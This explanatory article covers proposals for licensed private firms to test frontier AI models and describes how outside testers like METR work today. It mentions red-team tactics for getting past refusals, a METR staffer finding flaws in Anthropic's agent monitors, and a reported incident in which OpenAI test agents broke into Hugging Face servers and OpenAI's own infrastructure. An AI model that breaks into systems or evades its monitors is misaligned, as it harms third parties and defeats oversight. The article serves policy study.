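# Private testing firms for frontier AI: proposals for licensed independent auditors

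## What is the proposal for private AI testing firms?

Private AI testing firms test other companies' AI models for abilities or behaviour that could cause serious harm. Under several proposals, the law would require tests of the most capable models, private firms would compete to carry them out, and government would decide which firms may do so. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, presented the idea in a January 2024 *Wall Street Journal* essay, *How We Can Control AI*.

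Under Schmidt's proposal, any model above a set level of capability must be tested by private companies, which are certified by government and compete for the work. Developers, meaning the companies that train the models, pay for the testing, though philanthropists may help. Schmidt expected testers to specialise by risk, for example in biology or cyberattacks, and to use AI systems to test AI systems. A person can put perhaps a few hundred questions to a model in a working day, while a second model can put many thousands and reword each one until a version gets past the tested model's safeguards.

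Eight months earlier, Schmidt had said that governments lacked the expertise to regulate AI and should leave the job to the industry (Hetzner, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*). The 2024 proposal is still consistent with his doubts about government expertise, since officials would assess the testing firms rather than the models, but it no longer lets AI companies assess themselves.

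*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) had already proposed giving outside auditors privileged, secured access to a developer's private information so that they could check its claims. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had also described a market of licensed private regulators. Anthropic supported outside testing in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), published two months after Schmidt's essay. The company predicted that some form of it would become a legal requirement for widely deploying a model, and compared private testers to the accounting firms that audit company books. American bills and laws now call such a tester an independent verification organization, or IVO. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues,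 2026) describes an IVO as a licensed, independent body of experts that assesses whether an AI system meets set criteria.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that private firms can offer specialised expertise, pay better and grow faster than a government agency, and that spreading authority among several firms makes politically motivated investigations less likely. These advantages suggest that private firms could do the work, but whether they would do it honestly depends on who hires them.

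Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a single industry-funded body to test models, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that polices Wall Street under government supervision. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the testing had been shown to work, models would have to pass it before being deployed in the United States. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also want outside scrutiny of frontier models before public release, so the three disagree mainly about what kind of tester there should be.

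### Which models, and which dangers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Brundage and colleagues count a model as long as its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Laws usually go by the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can work out before training begins. The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Brundage and colleagues prefer to look at capability because computation is only loosely tied to danger.

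Schmidt's threshold was also a level of capability, which is slightly circular because someone has to test a model to learn whether the law requires testing it. Fortune (2026) reports that under the Hassabis plan, the standards body itself would write the benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) used to determine which models count as frontier.

Testers look for a few dangers. A model might help someone with little training make a biological weapon, or find and exploit flaws in computer systems for a criminal. It might also act against its operators' instructions in ways they cannot readily stop. Testers also check whether a model can automate AI research, because a model that can do the work of its developer's researchers could lead to more capable models faster than anyone can test them.

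Brundage and colleagues add to the list theft of the model itself and harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Kalkar and colleagues object to the focus on catastrophe and would require outside checks based on how a model is used. For example, if a company uses one model both to draft emails and to screen job applicants, only the screening may warrant an independent evaluation.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. For example, to test whether a model can break into an office network, a tester could build a practice network of ten computers, cut off from the internet, with a common type of security flaw and a password hidden on the tenth machine. The tester gives the model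 control of the first machine and tells it to find the password. If the model succeeds in 15 of 50 runs, its 30 per cent success rate is a measure of capability. To test behaviour on the same network, the tester instead gives the model a harmless job on the first machine, tells it to stay there, and counts the runs in which it goes into the other machines anyway.

In red teaming, which is less scripted, people or programs try to make a model fail or cause harm by any route they can find. If the developer has trained the public version of a model to refuse help with break-ins, a red team might pose as security staff or split the request into innocent-looking pieces, and keep trying until the model complies or time runs out.

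### Testing, auditing, certifying, licensing

Writers use "audit" for several of these things. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats a model audit as evaluations plus red teaming. According to *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), international standards reserve "audit" for processes and "evaluation" for products. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) calls its broader scheme "assurance" instead, partly because "audit" suggests a punishment after the fact. It helps to distinguish four jobs, whatever they are called.

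Testing examines a model, through evaluations or red teaming. An audit checks a company's practices, records or claims against a stated standard, and may include tests of the model. Many developers publish a frontier AI framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. If a developer promises in its framework to test each new model for biological risk before its own staff start using it, an auditor reads the logs and interviews staff to find out whether it did. Tests and audits can give opposite results, for example when a careless company happens to build a harmless model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company because even an unreleased model can do harm.

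A certificate is a testing firm's formal statement that a model or developer meets a standard. The standard has to come first, because a result such as the 30 per cent in the network test is neither a pass nor a fail until someone sets a written limit. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) describes three layers: regulation sets the legal minimum, standards translate it into technical specifications, and certification provides an independent check against those specifications.

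A licence is government permission for a testing firm to do work that the law recognises. Schmidt wrote of government "certifying" the testers, and California's statute uses the term "designation". These terms can be confused with the certificate that a tester gives to a model, but a licence applies only to the tester and is not an assessment of any particular model.

Licensing testers and requiring tests are separate policies, and American states have now adopted each without the other. Kalkar and colleagues explain that under California's September 2026 law, a state agency designates IVOs but developers do not have to hire one. Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, but its law names no authority to designate the auditors. Schmidt's scheme needs both licensing and mandatory testing. An early federal step resembled California's approach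 in that developers could decide whether to use the service. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body, selected Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes a division of labour in which government creates the benchmarks and independent firms run the tests.

### Who counts as a third party

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes the usual division of audits into three types. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own products. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract, or someone it hires, does the checking, as when a city government has facial recognition software checked for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body brought in for the audit typically applies standards set in advance.

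The word "ostensibly" matters there because the developer may still be paying the third party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses a stricter definition. It calls an auditor hired by the audited organisation merely "external" and reserves "third party" for someone that organisation did not hire, such as a regulator or a journalist. By this definition, Schmidt's scheme includes no third-party testing, since developers would be the testers' paying customers. Policy documents mostly follow the looser usage, so a reader can learn little from a phrase like "independent third-party audit" without knowing who chose the auditor and who paid.

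### One model's path to a certificate

A hypothetical developer called Larch finishes training a model in March, in a country with a scheme like Schmidt's. The legislature has already set the capability level above which testing is compulsory. A government agency has licensed six testing firms: two for biology, three for cyberattacks and one for loss of control.

Larch's own staff test the model first and find it well above the legal level. Larch then picks one firm for each risk and agrees a fee with each. (Kalkar and colleagues would instead have companies pay into a compulsory common fund and a separate administrator select the testers.) Before starting, each firm writes down which version of the model it will test, how it will test it, and what it needs to see. Larch gives the firms the version it intends to sell and a copy with few safeguards, because testers learn little about what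 a model can do when it refuses to answer.

The cyber firm starts with a fast, broad automated sweep, and its experts then focus on whatever the sweep flagged, an order Anthropic has recommended. The copy with few safeguards breaks into the practice network often enough to count as dangerous. Under this country's standard, the model can still be certified if the public version reliably refuses to help with such attacks. The public version fails this test when the red team poses as a company's security staff and gets the help it asked for. The firm reports the failure, Larch's engineers retrain the model, and the firm tests it again, also checking that the fix hasn't broken something else. This time the red team gives up after two weeks. The firm issues a certificate that covers only cyber risk and only that version. The other two firms finish their work and issue their own certificates.

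Larch sends the certificates to the agency and releases the model. Under the later stage of the Hassabis plan, a model that failed could not go on sale. Kalkar and colleagues would instead have testers supply "evidence, not verdicts" and leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what the evidence means for a release. In May Larch releases an improved version. The March certificates do not cover it, so at least some of the testing has to be repeated. Such retesting would be routine, because the average gap between releases at the leading companies is about two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

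### What the scheme depends on

The value of Larch's certificates depends on whether the tests are informative, the testers are independent, and anyone is required to act on the results.

If one team fails to get past a system's safeguards in two weeks, that doesn't show the safeguards will hold against millions of users with more time. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, also told NPR that evaluations are getting less accurate as the systems become more complex.

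The cyber firm's incentives threaten its independence, because Larch chose it, pays it, and will need a tester again in May. If the firm is strict in March, Larch can give the May contract to either of two licensed competitors. The agency could withdraw the licence of a firm that went easy on a client, but it would first have to find out, and the firm and the client know the most about how lenient the test was.

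Even a good test by an honest firm may not affect whether a model is released. In late September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI has since named four outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The White House pledge is voluntary, however, and an auditor that finds a fault may have no power to delay a release. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* considers the related objection that certification may change nothing if buyers do not care about it, and accepts that buyers, regulators and investors must treat a certificate as relevant to their decisions. Larch can release its model on schedule despite a bad report if no law or customer requires it to act on the findings.

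## How would a market of licensed private testers work?

Schmidt's scheme is a narrower version of an older idea, the regulatory market. In a regulatory market, government decides what regulation must achieve, and companies must buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. Gillian Hadfield proposed this for the whole economy in a 2017 book. She and Jack Clark applied it to AI in a December 2019 preprint, which they revised in 2023. The finished version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), appeared in the law journal *Jurimetrics* and cites Schmidt's essay as a call for a regulatory market in AI testing.

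A licensed testing firm would be one kind of private regulator. Besides testing models, a private regulator could write rules for its clients, monitor whether they comply, and fine them when they don't.

### The two problems it answers

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments have a "technical deficit", meaning that they cannot turn legal requirements into technical ones fast enough. A legislature can forbid developers to release a model that would help someone build a biological weapon, but a developer that wants to comply needs to know which requests to try on the model, how many times to try each, and how much help is too much. By the time an agency works out the answers, the developer may have released another model.

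Governments have mostly left such questions to standards bodies, which often pass them on to companies. For example, the international standard for managing AI inside a company requires the company to document its objectives and log what its systems do. According to Hadfield and Clark, it leaves all the technical detail to the company.

A state can be more specific. A Chinese standard requires a generative model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of the questions it should answer, with at least 500 test questions of each kind. The developer compiles the questions itself, so a high score may only mean that it chose easy ones.

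The second problem is a "democratic deficit". Engineers write most technical standards, and most of those engineers work for the companies that will adopt them. This caused little trouble in 1836, when the private Franklin Institute wrote safety standards for steam boilers, because everyone wanted to prevent boiler explosions on riverboats. But AI standards now cover matters on which people disagree. One international report on bias uses statistics to measure discrimination, whereas courts and agencies decide discrimination disputes by legal argument and are ultimately accountable to the public. Hadfield and Clark make the same objection to a developer's own red teaming, because the company's managers decide how much danger is acceptable.

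In a regulatory market, public officials would set the goals and private firms would find the methods. Hadfield and Clark want private investment in the methods because they expect that overseeing advanced AI will require AI tools, most of which nobody has built. They doubt that government could build these tools even if it could hire the engineers, because they think public employees lack the incentives and support to invent them. They mostly assert this, and a public institute that built good tests would be evidence against it.

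### From a public goal to a private licence

Self-driving cars are a simple example. Government first sets an outcome, which can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate, or a principle, such as keeping public confidence in road safety. Private regulators then apply for licences, and government grants them to several that show their methods will achieve the outcome. One might collect data from every vehicle and use machine learning to spot driving that makes an accident more likely, while another might send human inspectors.

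Every car company must contract with a licensed regulator and pay for its services. The contract and the government's authorisation together give the regulator the power to impose requirements on the company and collect fines. A company can switch to another licensed regulator that is cheaper or easier to work with.

Government keeps watching after it has issued the licences. It tracks accidents among each regulator's clients, and it can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients crash too often. It also has to keep the market competitive, perhaps by limiting any one regulator's market share or by making it cheap to switch. (Competition could still fail if only two or three companies build a given kind of AI.)

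Hadfield and Clark think such a market could make a government agency's job easier. The agency might have to oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and each regulator would have a commercial reason to report a competitor that cheats. In ordinary performance-based regulation, by contrast, the government sets the outcome and the regulated company decides how to achieve it.

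### Can regulators compete on price but not on strictness?

Hadfield and Clark say that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, not on how well they protect the public, because the licence is supposed to set the level of protection in advance. Suppose one regulator of car companies uses inspectors to keep its clients' accident rate below the limit and charges $5 million a year, while another does it with automatic monitoring and charges $2 million. A car company that switches to the second saves $3 million a year, and the roads are just as safe. If a third regulator charges $1 million and ignores bad driving, its clients' accident rate rises above the limit and it loses its licence.

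This works because car accidents are common enough to count. But an AI-enabled pandemic might happen once under a strict regulator and never under a lenient one. Suppose each regulator oversees five models for ten years, and each model's yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 under the strict regulator and 1 in 100 under the lenient one. The strict regulator then has about a 95 per cent chance of a clean record, and the lenient one about 60 per cent. After a decade, the government would more likely than not see two clean records, even though one regulator's models were ten times as dangerous. If a catastrophe did expose the lenient regulator, the government could revoke its licence only after the harm was done.

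For rare catastrophes, government needs a measure other than the number of disasters to hold testers to a fixed level of strictness. Hadfield and Clark's main example for frontier models relies on expert judgement.

### Red teaming for bioweapon risk

The example concerns the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government first announces when it expects to license red-teaming companies and sets a deadline for every frontier developer to have a paid contract with one. The rule applies whether developers publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or keep them private.

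Government then appoints a group of experts to issue the licences. They judge each applicant against the general principle that its work should give them "high confidence" that even state-of-the-art attacks on the models it tests would not make non-state groups better at producing the toxins on an official American list of bioterror agents. The experts decide what counts as high confidence, state-of-the-art and vulnerable. They give early guidance to companies that plan to apply, assess the first applicants, and then re-examine the licensed companies' methods and performance, perhaps often at first. Over time they add more detailed requirements or numerical measures.

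Hadfield and Clark expect the licences to create an industry. Nonprofit research groups that already test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, could attract much larger donations or become for-profit companies and raise money from investors.

The proposal describes the experts' oversight as a focus on outcomes, but "high confidence" is an opinion about a red team's methods. Suppose one applicant puts three biologists on each model for two weeks, and another puts ten on it for ten weeks. The experts can't tell how much danger the shorter test misses, so they license both. A developer comparing prices will probably hire the first company, and the second will have to cut its own tests to win business. To the extent that the experts can't tell a cheaper test from a weaker one, companies formally competing on price are also competing on strictness.

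A company could also show the experts its best work and do less for its clients. Government would therefore have to check the work done for clients, and Hadfield and Clark suggest how it could do this in other industries. It could check a regulator of banks by auditing a random sample of its clients' transactions for money laundering, and a regulator of drones by trying to break into the drones' software. An agency could similarly retest a sample of the models that a red-teaming company had approved. If it retested five and got weapons advice from three, it would have evidence against the company within weeks, before anyone had died.

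Retesting solves much of the counting problem, because missed weaknesses should be far more common than catastrophes. But it requires a public red team at least as good as the private one, and government's lack of such expertise was one reason for having a market. The public team could be smaller, since it would test only a sample. Hadfield and Clark accept that government would still need technical staff and a secure budget, and they cite the credit rating agencies before 2008 and the weak oversight of Boeing as warnings.

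When testing firms compete by using different methods, their work is harder for an agency to check. If one firm reports how many of 500 attacks succeeded and another reports the opinion of a panel of biologists, the agency cannot easily tell which test was stricter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls for a shared basis for comparing evaluators' results. However, standardising more of the test leaves private firms less room to invent better methods.

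### Seven regulators and three countries

Hadfield and Clark also want private regulators to operate across borders. In their example, seven private regulators offer to check whether facial recognition works better for some demographic groups than for others. Regulators 1, 2 and 3 audit a system's training data to see whether it represents the population. Regulators 4, 5 and 6 run statistical tests on the system's results in use. Regulator 7 convenes jury-like panels to judge whether sample cases show fair treatment.

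Canada licenses all seven regulators. Japan doesn't trust the juries and licenses only the first six. The United Arab Emirates doubts that good training data guarantees fair results, so it licenses only Regulators 4 to 7. A company that hires Regulator 1 can sell its system in Canada and Japan, and a company that hires Regulator 4 can sell in all three countries. A company that hires Regulator 7 can sell in Canada and the Emirates, but must hire a second regulator to sell in Japan.

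Each country can set its own targets for fairness, and a company may still satisfy all three through one regulator, without a treaty. Hadfield and Clark contrast this with an international effort to agree common rules for medical devices, which began in 1992 and had failed after twenty years. A poorer country could also save money by relying on the scrutiny that richer countries have already given a regulator.

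This could make regulation stricter or looser. A company that wants to sell everywhere has to hire a regulator that every large market accepts, which favours the stricter regulators. But Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that the company that hired Regulator 7 has a reason to lobby Japan to accept the juries.

Facial recognition is also an easier case than frontier models. If Japan licenses a poor regulator of facial recognition, most of the people it fails to protect are in Japan. If Japan licenses a poor tester for bioweapon risk, a model released there could help someone start an epidemic that spreads to Canada, even if Canada has refused to license that tester.

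### Dean Ball's voluntary version

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, names Hadfield and Clark's 2023 draft as one of his main inspirations but would make participation voluntary for developers. A legislature would create a commission of relevant agency heads and appointed members to license private governance bodies. A developer that signed up with one of these bodies would undergo a yearly audit. As long as it met the body's safety and security standards, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model could not sue it for damages. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

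Each private body would write its own standards. The commission would judge whether the body was competent and independent, but Ball would not give it broad power to make rules, because he worries about political interference and the gradual spread of regulation. Legislators could later set numerical targets, such as a maximum number of incidents causing injury or property damage, once they had enough data. Until then, no publicly set target would determine how strict the bodies had to be. Ball insists in *On Private Governance*, published in Hyperdimensional, that private governance does not mean governance by the industry. Still, in the early years a private organisation would decide how much risk the public should bear, which is close to what Hadfield and Clark call the democratic deficit.

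Ball likens the arrangement to bank supervision, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. A bank supervisor examines the whole bank, year after year, rather than approving each loan. Ball would likewise regulate the company rather than the individual model, since developers adjust their models almost weekly and future models may learn continuously. The certificate that Larch earned in March would therefore remain valid when it released a new model in May. However, a yearly audit might miss a lot when developers release new models so often. The comparison is also imperfect because a bank cannot opt out of supervision.

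Ball relies on a collective penalty to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient body. The commission can revoke the licence of a body it finds negligent, for example one that ignored a client's violations, and every client of that body then loses its legal protection. A careful developer therefore has a reason to avoid a body that also certifies careless ones.

How well this works depends on how likely the commission is to act. Suppose a lenient body saves a developer $10 million a year, and the legal protection is worth $500 million to the developer. The developer should leave the lenient body only if it thinks the chance of revocation is above 2 per cent a year. If the commission mostly waited for disasters, the risk might never get that high. The commission might also hesitate to punish a negligent body if half the industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong, would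 lose protection at once. Ball calls the power a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct.

In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Anton Leicht supports the plan for cases where market forces drive AI development, but he sees limits to it for transformative AI and in cases where AI has become a matter of national security. For example, a developer working mainly for the military would have less to fear from a private lawsuit or the loss of its certificate.

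### Fathom's model legislation

AI Frontiers reports that Fathom, the nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he published his paper, has turned his proposal into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes, and IVOs compete to verify that AI systems meet them. Companies take part voluntarily, in return for a mark of trust and "legal clarity". The model combines a public standard like that in Hadfield and Clark's scheme with voluntary participation like that in Ball's.

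According to Fathom, legislators in California, Ohio and Virginia have introduced bills based on the model, but the results so far are modest. California's SB 813 failed. Virginia's law, which Fathom (2026) celebrated as the first to advance the model, directs a state commission to study it. Connecticut went further and passed a voluntary pilot. Fathom says testers in the pilot will check AI products against safety standards that the state sets, and AI Frontiers says the state may approve up to five testers.

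Under a voluntary scheme, the developer most likely to fail has the least reason to join. Ball's partial answer would be that such a developer stays exposed to lawsuits and that corporate customers will prefer a certified supplier. These incentives are weaker for a company that doesn't expect anyone to trace a harm back to its model.

Fathom doesn't claim that a market alone would be enough. Its *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* describes earlier cases, including finance and the internet, in which private bodies coordinated technical matters well but more was needed, such as public supervision in finance. Fathom also ran a simulation of how testers, regulators and developers would deal with one another, and of what happens when something goes wrong. Its *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* treats these questions as unresolved, at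 a time when states were already considering the bills.

### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic's 2024 post on third-party testing mentions regulatory markets only in a footnote, as something some countries may try. Anthropic expected private companies, universities and governments all to take part in testing, with government agencies handling tests that involve classified information. It wanted the law to require only a small set of tests. It argued that tests should be both accurate and easy to run, because inaccurate tests achieve little and tests that are hard to run favour the richest companies.

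Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) is more specific. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would have to publish a report on the risks at least every six months. Each would also have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage.

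The evaluator would give a second opinion on the developer's own assessment. It would read the risk report without the public version's redactions, examine the developer's most capable models, and question the company. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of risk. The developer generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, except to protect confidential information. Readers would therefore see the evaluator's reasons, whereas a certificate shows only that a model passed.

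Anthropic worries about "evaluator shopping", in which developers look for the evaluator that will ask the least of them. It suggests that agencies could rate evaluators, for example on the rigour of their published reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, especially in high-stakes cases. A common industry fund could pay them. If a country adopted all of this, developers would neither choose nor directly pay their evaluators, and evaluators would get more work by being rigorous. This is nearly the reverse of Hadfield and Clark's market, where a private regulator wins clients by being cheap and easy to work with. The agency would still have to recognise rigour, which is the same difficulty the bioweapon experts face.

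In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay released with the framework, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to airplanes and wants government to be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous one. He is less committed to private testers, and says the testing could be done either by an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration or by private organisations that government authorises and inspects. He calls the second option a "regulatory markets" approach. The framework similarly allows that government evaluators might eventually replace private ones.

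As an optional safeguard against abuse of power, the framework would let policymakers forbid the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. The agency could then act only if the developer had skipped a required step, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's own assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. This would make the choice of evaluator matter a great deal. If a qualified evaluator with full access underestimated the risk of Larch's model, and Larch's own report did too, the agency might be sure that the model was dangerous and still have no grounds to stop it.

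Anthropic would itself have to obey these rules, and Ball notes that the same is true of Clark's company under his own scheme. But Anthropic's framework does leave out one benefit that Ball offers developers. Anthropic says that complying with a federal regime should not by itself protect a company from liability under state law.

### Who decides, who pays, and what follows from failure

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who picks the tester | Who pays | What follows from failure |
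|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Government sets outcomes; private regulators set technical requirements | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The regulator can impose requirements or fines; a lax regulator can lose its licence |
| Ball | Each licensed private body | The developer, if it takes part | Typically the developer, according to AI Frontiers | The developer loses its legal protection; if the body loses its licence, all its clients do |
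| Fathom | Government sets outcomes | Typically the developer, if it takes part | Typically the developer, according to AI Frontiers | The developer goes without the mark of trust and the legal benefit |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Industry, government and academia together; the law requires a few tests | Left open | Developers pay contractors; government funds public oversight | Left open; a developer might remove a dangerous ability or limit who can use it |
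| Anthropic, 2026 | The law names four risks; each developer writes its own safety framework | The developer, or random assignment | Left open; options include public money and an industry fund | An agency can seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use |

The two voluntary schemes can only withhold a benefit from a developer that fails. Anthropic's 2026 framework is the only one of the five that explains how government could keep a dangerous model off the market. OpenAI's plan for federal law, published the same month, does not let the evaluator block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

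A single supervised body of the kind Hassabis wants would leave developers no choice of tester. They couldn't shop for a lenient one, but they also couldn't leave a slow or incompetent one. The idea of a single body gained support quickly in 2026. Lawfare reports that Google adopted it in June and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then helped develop a version for the White House to consider.

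Every version of the market also needs competent testing firms before the law can require anyone to hire them. The Council on Foreign Relations says that no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. Hadfield and Clark expect the promise of licences to attract investors. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* instead proposes that government do the testing first and hand it over gradually as a healthy private market develops. Even then, government would approve the private firms and keep the power to step in when they fail. Starting with public testing would also give the agency the expertise it later needs to check private testers. But private firms have less reason to invest while government does the testing and has set no date for stopping.

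## Who tests frontier models from outside today, and on what terms?

A few private organisations test frontier models. They have no government licence, and in most cases no law obliges a developer to give them access. Each tester negotiates with each developer over what the tester may see, how long it has and what it may publish.

### The testers and their money

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. However, it accepts free access to models and free tokens, the units of text that developers bill for. METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided them.

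In 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. One METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) and found several new vulnerabilities. Other staff reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, which set out the company's case about how dangerous its models are. In late 2025 METR told donors that it could put about $5 million to good use in 2026 on each of its main lines of work (METR 2025).

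SecureBio, another nonprofit, covers biological risks. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, meaning they pursue their own aims while hiding this from the people in charge. Irregular, a venture-funded security company, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

Other companies do this work as one of several businesses. Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models. The American government chose Scale AI as an evaluator in 2025. Developers of any size could take Scale AI's test and choose whether to share the results with the government. Four months after Scale AI's selection was announced, Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49 per cent of the company.

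### What the agreements allow

The developer decides when the tester gets a model and when the model launches, so it controls how much time there is to test the model and fix problems before launch. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, gives its cyber tester a model ten days before a fixed launch date. If the tester gets past the safeguards on the ninth day, Larch has one day to fix them, and the tester has no time to check the fix.

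Reviews of risk reports often come out after the model's release. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) published a review on 8 May concluding that the report did not adequately support this claim, but customers had already been using the model for three months. A review this late may improve the next report, but it cannot delay the release of the model it covers.

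Access varies a great deal, even when the tester and developer are the same. For a review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted risk report, a critique by one of its internal teams, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. A year later, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

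Testers also promise to keep secrets. Reuters saw a contract that can bar a testing firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. METR sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, which it applies even to its funding and its relationships with developers (METR, 2026). This secrecy is a problem because a developer's trade secrets are often the best evidence of how dangerous its models are.

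Some agreements let the developer block a report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or to redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. But the public doesn't see vetoed reviews, so published reviews can't show how often developers use a veto.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with four developers. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their approval. It had also offered companies a "silent exit", which let them leave the pilot without publicity, so a reader can't tell whether another company took part, disliked the findings and left. METR writes that it depends on good working relationships with companies, had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim.

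Redactions mattered most in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR interviewed staff and analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks, including test scores for unreleased models. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR was allowed to say so and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

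ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers still have to take METR's estimate largely on trust.

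On the same day, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about the risks that Anthropic's models posed in July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed a threshold in its policy for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Anthropic promised its own report on where it stands against that policy. The company wrote the threshold and will also judge whether it has crossed it, so METR's disagreement has no automatic effect on any release.

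### METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher under contract to METR examine what the agents had done.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on 29 July. They asked:

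- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how their reasoning developed
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself had contributed (a question that OpenAI added)

The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. It also left out a later episode in which agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

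The investigators were to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and step-by-step reasoning. It had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion, which tends to miss agents that stayed out of the attack, so the set was a poor guide to how many had joined in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice. On the third visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, covering every agent it could find that had used the agents' main message board.

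The investigators spent six days there in all and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The Decoder reports that METR had earlier listed what a thorough investigation needs, including running every model involved, trying to reproduce the behaviour, and searching the training data for similar incidents.

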